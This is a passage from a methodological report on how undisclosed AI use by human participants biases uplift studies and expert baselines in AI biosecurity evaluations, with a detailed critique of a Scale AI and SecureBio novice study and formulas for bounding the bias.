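Xu and Malkin asked everyone in their surveys whether they had used AI and promised that their answers would not affect their pay. None of the 150 people on Prolific admitted it, although the copy-paste test had flagged five of them. In the standard survey on Mechanical Turk, 19 of 49 people admitted using AI, while the main test, which counted confessions as well as pasting, flagged 41. In the 2023 prevention experiment, most of the people caught by strict behavioural checks did not confess either.

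Even confessions can be wrong. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading may admit to cheating by accident, which Xu and Malkin suspect contributed to the high rate of confessions on Mechanical Turk. An accidental confession is still a reason to distrust that person's data.

People are more forthcoming about their past behaviour. In a survey of 180 LLM users for *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 said they had at some time concealed their use. They had less to lose by telling the truth than if they had been confessing to cheating in the study they were taking part in.

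Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues propose an "amnesty", a period after the study in which participants can admit breaking the rules and researchers can then exclude their data. This goes further than a question at the end of a survey because researchers explicitly promise that confessing will have no consequences. The interviews include no test of whether an amnesty leads to more confessions. The flagged participants on Prolific stayed silent, which suggests that a promise about pay is not enough. They may have worried about their standing on the platform, and an expert taking part under their own name may worry about their reputation.

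Researchers should get more honest answers about cheating if they pay everyone before asking, so that participants don't risk their pay by confessing. It should also help to ask separately about chatbots, AI search summaries, posted answers and other people, because some participants would not think of a search summary as AI. Someone outside the research team could collect the answers and pass on only totals, but researchers then couldn't exclude participants who admitted cheating.

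Excluding people who confess can distort an uplift study much as dropout does. If mainly struggling control participants turned to AI, removing them leaves a stronger control group to compare with a treatment arm that still includes its struggling participants.

### Randomised response

Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, lets researchers ask a sensitive question without learning any individual's true answer. Suppose each of 600 control participants privately rolls a die before answering whether they used forbidden AI. Those who roll a one must say yes, those who roll a six must say no, and everyone else must tell the truth. A "yes" doesn't prove that the person used AI, because the die may have required that answer.

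Researchers can still estimate the overall rate. About 100 people should roll a one and about 100 a six, which leaves about 400 truthful answers. If 180 people say yes, about 80 of those answers were truthful, so the estimated rate of cheating is 80 out of 400, or 20%.

*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) sets out the general version of the method, in which rule-breakers and rule-keepers each say yes with a known probability. The estimate is

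**true rate = (share saying yes − a) / (b − a)**

where *a* is the probability that a rule-keeper says yes and *b* the probability that a rule-breaker does. In the example, *a* is 1/6 and *b* is 5/6, so the estimate is (0.30 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 20%. This is the same correction as for an imperfect detector, with *b* as the sensitivity and *a* as one minus the specificity. The advantage is that researchers know both numbers, because they chose the rules for the die.

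That holds only if participants follow the rules, and often some do not, because honest people dislike saying yes to something they have not done. If 30 of the 100 people who rolled a one said no instead, the number of yes answers would fall to 150 and the estimate to 12.5%. If nobody had cheated and 20 of those 100 had said no, the estimate would be minus 5%.

Confusion pushes the estimate up. If nobody had cheated but 60 of the 600 participants misunderstood the instructions and answered at random, the result would suggest that 5% had cheated. Cheaters can also lie when the die tells them to be truthful. Online participants have an extra reason to lie if the die is on the screen, because they may suspect the researchers can see the roll. Using a real die or coin avoids this problem.

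The noise that protects participants also makes the method imprecise. If the true rate is 20%, the design in the example needs about three times as many people as a direct question to be equally precise. With 76 people, the size of Hong and colleagues' control arm, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Randomised response is therefore practical for large online studies but not for most laboratory trials or expert baselines.

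### Confession compared with chat histories

A list experiment uses the same principle without a die. Researchers show one random group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask each person only how many are true of them. The difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. According to *Hidden Topics* (2026), the method works only if people report their totals honestly and the extra statement does not change how they count the others.

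Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used a list experiment to test whether anonymity makes people admit more. In July 2026 they surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific about whether they had ever used AI to help with a study there. When asked directly, 11.3% said yes. The list experiment's estimate was 14.2%, not significantly different.

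The researchers also had a much better source, the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific participants who all used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched the times of the messages with the studies these participants had taken and found that 68.4% had used ChatGPT to help with at least one study.

The two samples are not directly comparable, but their differences do not explain the whole gap. About 63% of the people in the survey used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, and nobody else had, about 43% of the whole sample should have said yes. The people who donated their histories were heavy users of Prolific, averaging about 1,750 submissions each, so they had more chances to use AI than many others. Even so, many people in the survey probably did not report their use.

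They may have forgotten rather than lied, particularly if they had asked a chatbot about only one question two years earlier. Only 13.5% of the donors had used ChatGPT on at least 2% of their submissions, a share close to the 11–14% who admitted using it in the survey. Anonymity does not help people remember, which is a reason to ask participants as soon as a study ends.

In the histories, ChatGPT contributed to answers in only 1.0% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, and 5% of the donors accounted for 64% of the submissions that used it. The high rates in earlier experiments, on tasks such as summarising medical abstracts, are therefore not typical of Prolific studies as a whole. But the 1.0% figure is not a reliable guide to AI evaluations either, because participants were more likely to use ChatGPT in studies that took longer or paid more, and human baseline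 studies usually do both. The figure also excludes other chatbots, although 76.5% of the donors used at least one other AI service more than once a month.

Ordinary safeguards miss much of the AI use. Prolific's own AI detector checks only open-ended questions, but in 52.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, ChatGPT helped with a choice, a rating or another fixed type of answer. Sehgal and colleagues also confirmed 60 cases of ChatGPT use despite an explicit ban in work that the researchers running the study had to approve or reject, and those researchers approved and paid for all 60.

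Timing alone would have been misleading, even with access to the histories. Participants sent ChatGPT a message during 12,564 submissions, but in more than 40% of these the exchange did not contribute to an answer. Some people were using ChatGPT for something else, which would look the same as cheating in a log of page exits.

Researchers could ask participants to share their chat histories from the days of the study. These would include chats in the evenings and on phones, which screen recordings miss, as long as participants used the same account everywhere. Sharing the histories would also expose many private conversations, so many participants might refuse, and those who had cheated would have the most reason to refuse.

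## The Scale AI and SecureBio novice study and its three safeguards

Zhang and colleagues could not rule out hidden AI use in their novice study, published in February 2026. They argue that any such use did little harm because of three safeguards: the platform logged calls to the AI models, most participants on the written tasks were staff working in person, and pay was hourly with no reward for a high score. These safeguards give some protection to the results of the ten people who did the written tasks, but much less to those of the 47 who did the coding tasks.

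### What the study did and found

Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, ran the study with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. The ten participants on the written tasks had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered questions from six benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, with a limit of 1.5 hours for most questions. The 47 others had backgrounds in science or technology and did coding tasks from two more benchmarks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours.

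Participants in both arms could search the internet, and those in the treatment arm could also use several leading LLMs. Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since their previous submission.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that LLM access raised overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The table compares this result with scores on four individual tests.

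| Test | Control | Treatment | Ratio of scores | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks, model estimate | about 5% | over 17% | about 3.5 | 4.16 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (written) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (written) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| *ABC-Bench*, one of three tasks (coding) | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 17.5 |
| Long-Form Virology (coding) | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

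The study's abstract describes novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. At 5% accuracy the odds are 5/95, or 0.053, and at 17% they are 17/83, or 0.205, which is 3.9 times as high. The published figure is a little higher because 5% and 17% are rounded. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. The two ratios are close when scores are low and differ more as scores rise, as the coding task from *ABC-Bench* shows. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, repeats the claim as "roughly 4x more accurate".

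The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. If the control arm's accuracy was 5%, the treatment arm's would be between 12% and 27%, and even 12% would be a large improvement.

Novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the experts scored 22.2%.

LLMs alone often did better than the novices who used them. On one written benchmark, the LLMs scored 49.2% and the treatment arm scored 25.3%. A control participant who pasted a question into a good chatbot and submitted its answer unchanged might therefore have outscored most of the treatment arm. A few such participants could raise the control average more than one would expect from the treatment arm's scores.

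### What the log covered

Like any log of a supplied AI tool, the platform's log could not expose a control participant who used a personal ChatGPT account.

The log was also incomplete for the treatment arm. It did not automatically capture Deep Research, a feature of Google's Gemini that searches the web and writes a long report, so participants had to export and upload those reports. They used Deep Research in 37.5% of treatment tasks, and part of the record for those tasks depended on what they uploaded. This gap makes it harder to describe how novices used AI, but it hardly affects the assessment of contamination, because treatment participants were allowed to use AI.

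Participants also agreed not to share the benchmark questions outside the study. This may have discouraged off-platform use, because a control participant who pasted a question into a personal chatbot would have broken two rules.

### Staff who worked in person

The second safeguard applies to "most" of the participants on the written tasks. There were only ten, so between one and four of them presumably worked elsewhere. If the ten were split evenly between the arms, a single cheater in the control arm would account for about a fifth of that arm's written answers.

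Zhang and colleagues do not describe anyone watching the staff who worked in person. Even the proctors in Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment missed most of the students who later admitted using AI, and an office without proctors should deter cheating less than a proctored room.

Employment is probably a better safeguard than location. An employee caught breaking the rules risks more than an anonymous crowd worker does, and may care whether the study is any good. But employees also know each other, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants from the same organisation may help one another in ways that defeat a study's purpose. If a control participant asked a colleague in the treatment arm for help, the log would record only the colleague's permitted use of a model. Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio co-wrote both that standard and the novice study.

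The argument based on in-person work does not apply to the coding participants. They made up more than four-fifths of the sample, did the longest tasks and, as programmers, were probably the most used to working with AI. Programmers often ignored the ban on AI in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots.

Long-Form Virology, the one benchmark on which the LLMs did not help, was also a coding benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the benefit disappeared because they gave both arms the key research paper, so nobody had to search for it. This explanation is reasonable, and the large gap on the *ABC-Bench* task suggests that coding participants did not generally cheat. But hidden AI use would also bring the two arms' scores closer together, and the study's only safeguards against it on this benchmark were its log and its pay scheme.

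### Hourly pay and self-run timers

Participants on the written tasks earned $28 an hour and those on the coding tasks earned $50, regardless of their scores. The stopping rule also reduced the temptation to cheat, because control participants who were stuck could submit a best guess and move on, so they didn't need a chatbot to finish.

However, participants timed themselves, starting a timer for each task and pausing it for breaks. If their pay depended on those timers, someone could have finished early with a chatbot and left the timer running. The half-hourly checkpoints would have made this a little harder, because the participant would have had to submit plausible guesses at each one. Self-timing also makes the time limits hard to enforce in either arm, since a person can pause the timer and keep reading.

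Because the study found a large uplift, low effort in the control arm is a more serious concern than cheating. Hourly pay gave participants little reason to persist, and the stopping rule let them give up.

### Evidence in the participants' notes and scores

The study contains some evidence about compliance beyond its three safeguards. After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. The control participants' notes in the appendix seem to come from people who worked without a chatbot. One describes watching an entire video course to understand a piece of software, and another complains of resorting to Reddit.

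These notes are weak evidence on their own because everyone knew the rules. The suggested prompts were also written as if control participants had complied. They covered how those participants had found information without an LLM and where one might have helped, but not whether they had used one. Hong and colleagues did ask this in their laboratory trial.

The style of the responses is more informative. Treatment participants averaged 92 words per response, and control participants averaged 41. Treatment responses also contained more step-by-step lists, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that treatment responses often included text written by a model. The two arms would have looked more alike if most control participants had been pasting from chatbots. A minority could still have done so, and the comparison would not detect anyone who used a chatbot only to choose between multiple-choice options.

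Across the checkpoints, treatment scores rose on most benchmarks, while control scores stayed largely flat. If many control participants had struggled for an hour and then turned to a chatbot, their later answers should have improved. The scores would not reveal people who used a chatbot from the start, however, and control scores could also have stayed flat because participants had stopped trying.

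Together, the style and the flat scores are better evidence than the log is that most control participants obeyed the ban, but they are little help in telling whether one or two broke it.

### The questions that participants found online

The breach that Zhang and colleagues did notice need not have involved AI at all. Some participants found benchmark questions posted online.

Ending data collection early for one benchmark prevented further leaks but made the sample smaller. For another benchmark, the study again relied on honesty by asking participants not to look at the answers. A participant searching for a phrase from the question may still see the answer before realising what the page is.

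A posted answer could help either arm. Control participants probably had more chances to find one because they relied entirely on searching, which would make the uplift look smaller. But a model that searches the web might find the same page and include the answer in its response without the participant knowing where it came from.

None of the three safeguards was designed to catch this. The log recorded calls to models but not visits to websites, and a participant paid by the hour could come across the answers as easily as anyone else. If the participants reported the problem themselves, that would be slight evidence that they were honest.

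### The unexplained "LLM refusal" code

One table in the study could easily be mistaken for proof of cheating. It gives the share of participants whose notes showed various behaviours, including "LLM refusal" for 22.1% of the control arm and 24.7% of the treatment arm. A chatbot can refuse only someone who is using it, so a reader might conclude that more than a fifth of the control arm broke the rules by using one.

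The table does not support that conclusion. The study's codebook defines 21 behaviours, and "LLM refusal" is not among them. The closest is "jailbreak difficulty", for participants who struggled with a model's safety filters. The table marks this code, and all the others for using an LLM, as not applicable to the control arm. If "LLM refusal" described the participants' own chatbots, it should not apply to the control arm either.

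The refusals more likely came from the LLM that Zhang and colleagues used to code the notes. Many of the notes discuss viruses, a subject on which models sometimes refuse requests, and a model coding them would have refused about equally often in both arms. The rates were similar, with an adjusted estimate of the difference of about two percentage points, far from statistically significant. This explanation fits the table much better than widespread cheating does, though the study does not confirm it.

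The percentages also cannot be shares of distinct people, because no fraction of 57 or fewer participants rounds to 22.1%. All the control figures in the table fit a total of 68 and all the treatment figures fit a total of 77, so the table apparently includes some people more than once, perhaps once for each benchmark.

This also affects one of the study's best-known findings, that 89.6% of treatment participants had little difficulty with the models' safeguards. The figure, which matches 69 out of 77, is the share of participants whose notes did not mention any difficulty. Some may have met refusals and not thought them worth writing about, just as a control participant who used a chatbot could have left it out.

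### How the study's disclosure compares

*STREAM (ChemBio)* was written mainly for benchmark tests of AI models, but it includes requirements for human baselines. For partial credit, a developer must report how long participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, the report must also cover how participants were motivated, how much time they actually spent, and any problems researchers noticed, including poor compliance. Zhang and colleagues disclosed a good deal by this standard, including the time limits, the permitted tools, both pay rates and the problem with the posted questions.

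An appendix to *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who had run them. It warns that control participants may use commercial AI tools "after hours", and it recommends that researchers do the following:

- monitor compliance, for example by giving participants devices with monitoring tools or other controls
- report what they did to prevent rule-breaking and contamination
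- describe notable breaches and discuss how these may have affected the results.

Zhang and colleagues did fairly well on reporting and less well on monitoring. Their appendix usefully acknowledges that the study "relied on the honest effort of the participants", which many readers would not have guessed from the mention of logs and in-person staff.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which appeared three months after the study, recommends measures beyond the study's safeguards. It recommends that researchers define compliance in measurable terms, such as using the assigned AI tool on more than 80% of tasks, compare non-compliance between the arms, and verify that the treatment arm used AI and the control arm did not. In the novice study, the platform's log could largely establish that the treatment arm used AI, but nothing in the study's design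 could establish that the control arm did not.

Developers' own reports are harder to compare. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three system cards (documents describing a developer's safety testing of a new model) from spring 2025 against the standard. OpenAI's card for o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. All three cards came out before the standard did, so the scores reflect ordinary practice at the time, not a failure to comply.

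The three cards all used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which was also part of the novice study. Google DeepMind's card gave no expert scores for it or for its other chemical and biological benchmarks. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. But without any human scores, readers of the card could not ask how those experts worked or whether they followed the rules.

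Reed and colleagues left out uplift studies because the standard does not yet cover them, so their comparison cannot show how openly developers report cheating in their own trials. The omission matters because developers do run such trials. Anthropic's Claude 4 card describes a controlled trial of AI help with acquiring biological weapons and planning their use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that such a trial is less valuable if outsiders cannot examine its methods.

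Even good disclosure may not reach most readers. Scale Labs' public summary of the novice study reports the benefit of LLM access and the comparison with experts, but it does not mention off-platform use or the questions found online. *From Protocol to Pipette* also omits both. The omission probably does little harm here because the study found a large uplift, but it would matter more if the study had found none.

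## What results still show when off-platform use cannot be excluded

Most studies that let participants go home or keep their phones cannot rule out off-platform AI use. Their results can still be informative because secret AI use changes scores in fairly predictable ways. A reader who knows both arms' scores can often work out how much cheating there could have been and whether it would change the conclusion.

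### How hidden use dilutes an effect

Suppose novices would score U on average without AI and T with it, so the true uplift is T − U. A share c of the control arm secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the treatment arm does. The control average is then (1 − c) × U + c × T. Subtracting this from T gives

**measured difference = (1 − c) × (T − U)**

If novices score 20% alone and 40% with AI, and a quarter of the controls cheat by using AI, the control average rises to 25%. The measured uplift is then 15 percentage points instead of 20.

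This kind of cheating shrinks the expected difference but does not reverse it. A smaller difference is harder to detect, so the number of participants needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c)². The table shows how this affects a trial designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the true effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Controls secretly using AI | Share of the effect that remains | Participants needed, relative to a clean trial | Chance of detection without extra participants |
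|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.0 times | 80% |
| 5% | 95% | 1.1 times | 76% |
| 13% | 87% | 1.3 times | 68% |
| 30% | 70% | 2.0 times | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.0 times | 29% |

A study planned for 300 people would need about 400 at a rate of 13%, which Cruces and colleagues estimated in their Argentine control arm, and about 600 at 30%.

Cheaters rarely benefit exactly as much as the treatment arm. A more general version of the formula is

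**measured difference = true difference − c × (average gain of those who cheat)**

Cheaters gain less if they use AI only occasionally, or if their chatbot refuses to help. In Hong and colleagues' Boston laboratory trial, the treatment arm had access to models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. A control participant who cheated with an ordinary chatbot at home might have been refused more often.

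Control participants who cheat can also gain more from LLMs than treated participants do, for example by submitting a chatbot's answer unchanged. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, one of the written tests used by Zhang and colleagues, LLMs alone scored 49.2% and novices with LLMs scored 25.3%. If unaided novices would score 10%, a control participant who copied the LLM's answers would gain 39 points, while the average treated participant gained 15. The two arms would then score the same if 39% of control answers were copied, and the control arm would score higher if more were.

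When unaided scores are low, cheating by controls distorts the ratio between groups more than the difference. Suppose AI raises accuracy from 2% to 17%. If a tenth of the controls cheat and score as well as the AI group, the control average rises to 3.5%. The difference then falls from 15 points to 13.5, while the ratio falls from 8.5 to 4.9. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, controls scored about 5% and the LLM group about 17%. If a tenth of those controls cheated in the same way, the true unaided score would be about 3.7%, and LLMs would have multiplied novices' accuracy by about 4.6 instead of 3.4.

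### What the scores can rule out

The control arm's score limits how many of its answers can have been AI-assisted, assuming those answers were as good as the treatment arm's. If the treatment arm's average score is T and a share c of control answers were assisted, the control average would be at least c × T, even if every unaided answer was wrong. So c cannot exceed the control average divided by T.

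The limit is about 29% for the overall estimates by Zhang and colleagues, which were 5% and 17%. It is 18% for the Virology Capabilities Test, where the scores were 0.051 and 0.277.

The true share should be lower, since unaided novices presumably get some questions right. The estimate of c falls to 14% if they would have scored 3% overall, and to 8% if they would have scored 4%. Unaided novices could still score near zero on the virology test, because participants had to mark every correct statement and no others. Random guessing succeeds once in 16 attempts with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten.

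These limits apply to answers, and the share of people who cheated could be larger or smaller. Each of the ten people on the written tasks alternated between working with and without LLMs, so someone who cheated on every control task would account for about a tenth of the control answers. The 18% limit therefore allows for roughly two people who cheated on every control task, or more who cheated occasionally.

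The same reasoning gives a range for the uplift. The average score of unaided novices cannot be below zero, and if secret AI use never made a control participant's answers worse, it cannot be above the control group's average. The true uplift must then lie between the measured difference and the treatment group's average score.

| Test | Most control answers that could be AI-assisted | Measured difference | Largest possible true difference |
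|---|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks, model estimate | 29% | 12 points | 17 points |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 18% | 23 points | 28 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 25% | 31 points | 41 points |
| *ABC-Bench*, one of three tasks | 21% | 61 points | 78 points |
| Long-Form Virology | No limit | −5 points | 53 points |

The ranges are fairly narrow, except on Long-Form Virology, because the controls scored so badly. They scored only five points overall, so cheating cannot have hidden more than five points of overall uplift.

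The limit on c depends on cheaters' answers being as good as the treatment arm's, but the range for the uplift does not. If cheaters were right only 10% of the time, because they used a poor chatbot or used AI only on the hardest questions, half of all control answers could have been AI-assisted. Those answers would still have added at most five points to the control average.

All these figures are uncertain because the samples were small. The virology test had 60 questions, with two participants for each. If one of the two worked without LLMs, the control score of 0.051 amounts to about three correct answers out of 60. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about 2% to 14%, and a control score of 14% would raise the limit on c from 18% to about half. The real uncertainty is greater because answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. For the overall estimate, holding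 the control score at 5% and using the two ends of the published confidence interval gives limits on c of 19% and 41%.

On Long-Form Virology, the controls outscored the treatment arm. They did better on three of the task's six parts, the treatment arm did better on one, and the arms were level on another. These scores are consistent with any amount of cheating by the controls, but cheating does not fully explain them, because controls who benefited from AI as much as the treatment arm did would only have caught up with it. Only about 15 people did the task, so chance could easily have produced this pattern.

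### Rescaling by the gap in AI use

If researchers can estimate how many people used AI in each arm, they can correct the measured effect. Cruces and colleagues estimate that, among less educated participants, 81% of the treatment arm and 11% of the control arm used AI. Assignment to the treatment arm therefore raised AI use by 70 percentage points, and it raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations. If the whole improvement came from those 70 points of extra use, the effect of using AI is

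**1.242 / 0.70 ≈ 1.8 standard deviations**

For more educated participants, the same calculation gives 0.834 / 0.71, or about 1.2. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate because it uses random assignment as an instrument, a source of variation in AI use that is unrelated to who chose to use AI. Cruces and colleagues mention the method but report the effect of access, which was their main interest.

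The estimate is valid only under several conditions.

- **Assignment must be random, and dropout must not undo it.** Of the 1,795 people assigned to an arm, 64% of the treatment arm and 66% of the control arm finished. Those who finished had similar characteristics in both arms, so this condition probably holds.
- **Assignment must change AI use substantially.** A gap of 70 points is ample. With a gap of 5 points, small errors would make the estimate almost worthless.
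- **Assignment must affect scores only through AI use.** The treatment arm also took a short tutorial before the task. It used a simple, unrelated exercise, so it probably did little else for their scores. If control participants were disappointed at having no assistant and tried less hard, however, the estimate would be too high.
- **Nobody may use AI only when denied it.** A few people might find a forbidden chatbot more appealing than a permitted one, but probably not many.
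- **Researchers must measure AI use correctly in both arms.** This is the weakest point, because the control figure comes from checks that miss phones and the treatment figure covers only the supplied assistant.

The estimate would be 1.5 standard deviations if none of the less educated controls had used AI, and 2.0 if 20% had. Hidden use of outside chatbots in the treatment arm would lower the estimate, because it would widen the gap in AI use.

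The supplied assistant and an outside chatbot may also not have been equally helpful. The assistant already had the business report that participants were to analyse, while a control participant using a chatbot had to paste in the report or describe it.

Even if all the conditions hold, the 1.8 figure describes only people who would use AI if offered it and not otherwise. It may not apply to those who would cheat in the control arm or ignore the assistant in the treatment arm.

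Besides cheating, the correction adjusts for the 19% of less educated treated participants who never used the assistant. Multiplying the effect of use by 81% gives the effect of offering AI, compared with a control group that really has none. That effect is 1.4 standard deviations, so contamination alone lowered the measured effect from about 1.4 to 1.2.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the intention-to-treat effect first and the rescaled estimate as a sensitivity check. That order is sensible because the intention-to-treat effect needs no assumptions about who cheated. Rescaling increases the estimate but also widens its confidence interval, so it can't make an inconclusive result conclusive.

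### Worst-case bounds for a laboratory task

Researchers can also calculate how far a result could move if nothing were known about the people who used AI. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 53 of 77 treated participants and 42 of 76 controls succeeded at cell culture, a difference of 13.6 points. Four controls admitted using AI, but the paper does not give their individual results, and nobody can know how they would have done without it.

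If the four people in the control arm had not used AI, the difference could have been anywhere from about 8 to 19 points. It would have been 19 points if all four succeeded but would have failed without AI, since the control arm would then have had 38 successes. It would have been 8 points if all four failed but would have succeeded without AI, giving the control arm 46 successes.

The lower figure is unlikely because it requires AI to have made four control participants fail. If AI never made a control participant fail, the range is 14 to 19 points. The top of that range is probably a little too high. If all four had succeeded, excluding them would have made the difference statistically significant (p of about 0.03), but Hong and colleagues report that excluding them changed no conclusions.

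Unreported use could widen the range. Each further control participant who used AI could move the difference by 1.3 points, raising it if AI turned a failure into a success and lowering it if AI turned a success into a failure. If the seven controls who did not answer the survey question had all used AI too, the range would run from −1 to 28 points, although those who withdrew early probably had few successes that AI could have caused.

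These bounds do not account for chance variation, which matters more here. The 95% confidence interval for the measured difference runs from −1.8 to 28.1 points, so a larger trial would have reduced the uncertainty far more than finding out what the four people did.

One can also calculate how much cheating it would take to hide an effect of a given size. If the true uplift were 20 points, about 32% of the controls would have had to get the full benefit of AI for it to appear as 13.6. That is 24 people, six times as many as admitted any use, and those who admitted it used AI in no more than a quarter of sessions. If the true uplift were 15 points, only about 9% of the controls, or seven people, would have had to get that benefit.

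The trial's main outcome, completing all three core tasks, was much more sensitive to off-platform use because only four treated participants and five controls succeeded. Four controls admitted using AI. If all four were among the five successes and would otherwise have failed, the difference would change from −1.4 percentage points to +3.9. The treatment arm would then be ahead, but four successes against one is far from statistically significant, so the trial would still have found no significant benefit.

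### Violations that make uplift look larger

Hidden AI use in the control arm usually makes AI look less useful, but some violations have the opposite effect. For example, participants in the treatment arm might use a stronger model than the one being studied. If the studied model adds 10 points, the stronger one adds 20, and a fifth of the treatment arm switches, the measured uplift is 12 points instead of 10.

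The extra two points matter more to a developer who wants to know how dangerous or useful one particular model is than to someone asking what people can achieve with any AI they can get. Hong and colleagues made switching less likely in the laboratory by blocking other companies' models. They had also chosen the three companies whose models did best on relevant biology tests, so a treated participant had little to gain from switching at the time. Participants in a study of an older or weaker model would be more tempted to switch, and their switching would distort the result more.

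Treated participants may also break a rule against using AI in a later test, as some did in Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment. That can make AI seem to have taught them more than it did.

Answers posted online can shrink or inflate the difference between the control and treatment arms. If participants in both arms find the answers to the same share of questions, the difference shrinks by that share. Suppose the control arm would have scored 5% and the treatment arm 17% without posted answers. If participants in both arms find 5% of the answers, the scores rise to about 10% and 21%. The difference falls only from 12 points to 11.4, but the ratio falls from 3.4 to 2.2. If only participants in the treatment arm find them, the difference rises to about 16 points.

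Posted answers also raise a group's score relative to groups that did not find them. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard test covering many subjects, the novices with LLMs scored 27.8% and the best LLM alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on this kind of question. But this was one of the two tests whose questions some participants had found online. A score of 27.8% matches 5 correct answers out of 18. If two of those came from posted answers, the novices would have scored 16.7% without them, below the best LLM.

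Participants can also carry knowledge from one condition to another without breaking any rule. The same ten people did the written tasks both with and without LLMs, so something they learned from a model might have helped them with a later control question, which would make the uplift look smaller. However, the alternating design largely cancels out differences in ability between people.

### When experts secretly use AI

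The dilution formula also applies to human baselines. If experts copy a share c of their answers from the model under evaluation, the gap between model and experts shrinks to (1 − c) times its true size. A model that is better than unaided experts will still score higher, apart from chance. If the experts use a stronger model, or combine a chatbot's answers with their own knowledge, they can outscore the model under evaluation and reverse the result.

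Suppose experts would score 30% unaided and 60% with a chatbot, and the model under evaluation scores 34%. If a fifth of the experts' answers are AI-assisted, the measured baseline rises to 36%. The researchers would then conclude that experts outperform the model, even though the model outperforms unaided experts.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with LLMs beat experts on two written tests, by 41.3% to 31.0% on human pathogens and by 27.7% to 22.2% on virology. Secret AI use by the experts would usually have narrowed these gaps, so it does not weaken the finding. The time limits do weaken it, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from the extra time.

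On the molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices 25.3%. Cheating could explain the whole gap if about 30% of the expert answers were AI-assisted and those answers scored 49.2%, as the best LLM did alone. That much cheating seems unlikely among experts, so their lead is probably real, though less cheating could still have exaggerated it.

Where AI is worse than the experts, experts who copy its answers lower the human baseline and make the model look better than it is. Experts would have little reason to copy answers they knew were poor, but they might copy on questions outside their speciality or when they wanted to finish early.

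### Which conclusions are conservative and which are fragile

A conclusion is conservative if hidden AI use would have made it harder to reach, and fragile if hidden AI use could have produced it. The table covers hidden use by control participants and by experts in a human baseline. It assumes that AI usually helps participants who cheat, except in the case where AI worsens performance.

| Conclusion | What hidden AI use does | Status |
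|---|---|---|
| AI improves performance | Makes the benefit look smaller | Conservative |
| AI worsens performance | Makes the harm look smaller | Conservative |
| AI makes little difference | Can hide a real benefit | Fragile |
| The uplift is no larger than a stated amount | Makes that amount too low | Fragile |
| The model outperforms experts | Raises the expert score | Conservative |
| Experts outperform the model | Raises the expert score | Fragile |
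| AI helps one group more than another | Depends on which group cheats more | Could be wrong either way |

The last row matters for claims about who benefits from AI. Suppose AI adds 1.5 standard deviations for everyone, but 30% of the highly educated controls cheat and none of the less educated do. The measured effect would be 1.05 for the highly educated and 1.5 for the less educated, and researchers would wrongly conclude that AI narrows the gap between them. In the Argentine experiment, the estimated cheating rates were much closer, at 15% and 11%. Rescaling the effects to account for cheating still leaves a larger benefit for the less educated, 1.8 standard deviations against 1.2, so different rates of cheating are unlikely to explain the main finding.

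Possible off-platform AI use also makes comparisons between studies less reliable. If one study measures an uplift of 10 points and another measures 14, the difference may only reflect better supervision of the control group in the second. Measured uplift could also fall over several years because more control participants have started using AI, even if the models are becoming more helpful.

A null result can still be informative. Close supervision and scores that limit c can show that hidden use was too rare to matter, and worst-case bounds may remain narrow. If at most 5% of a control arm could have cheated, and the upper confidence limit on uplift is 4 points, the true uplift is still unlikely to be much above 4. This argument requires evidence about compliance, which a finding of substantial uplift may not need.

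### Why a missed uplift gives false reassurance

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that underestimating AI can lead to complacency and too little investment in safety. Uplift studies inform developers' decisions about releasing models and setting safety thresholds, so a diluted effect can change those decisions.

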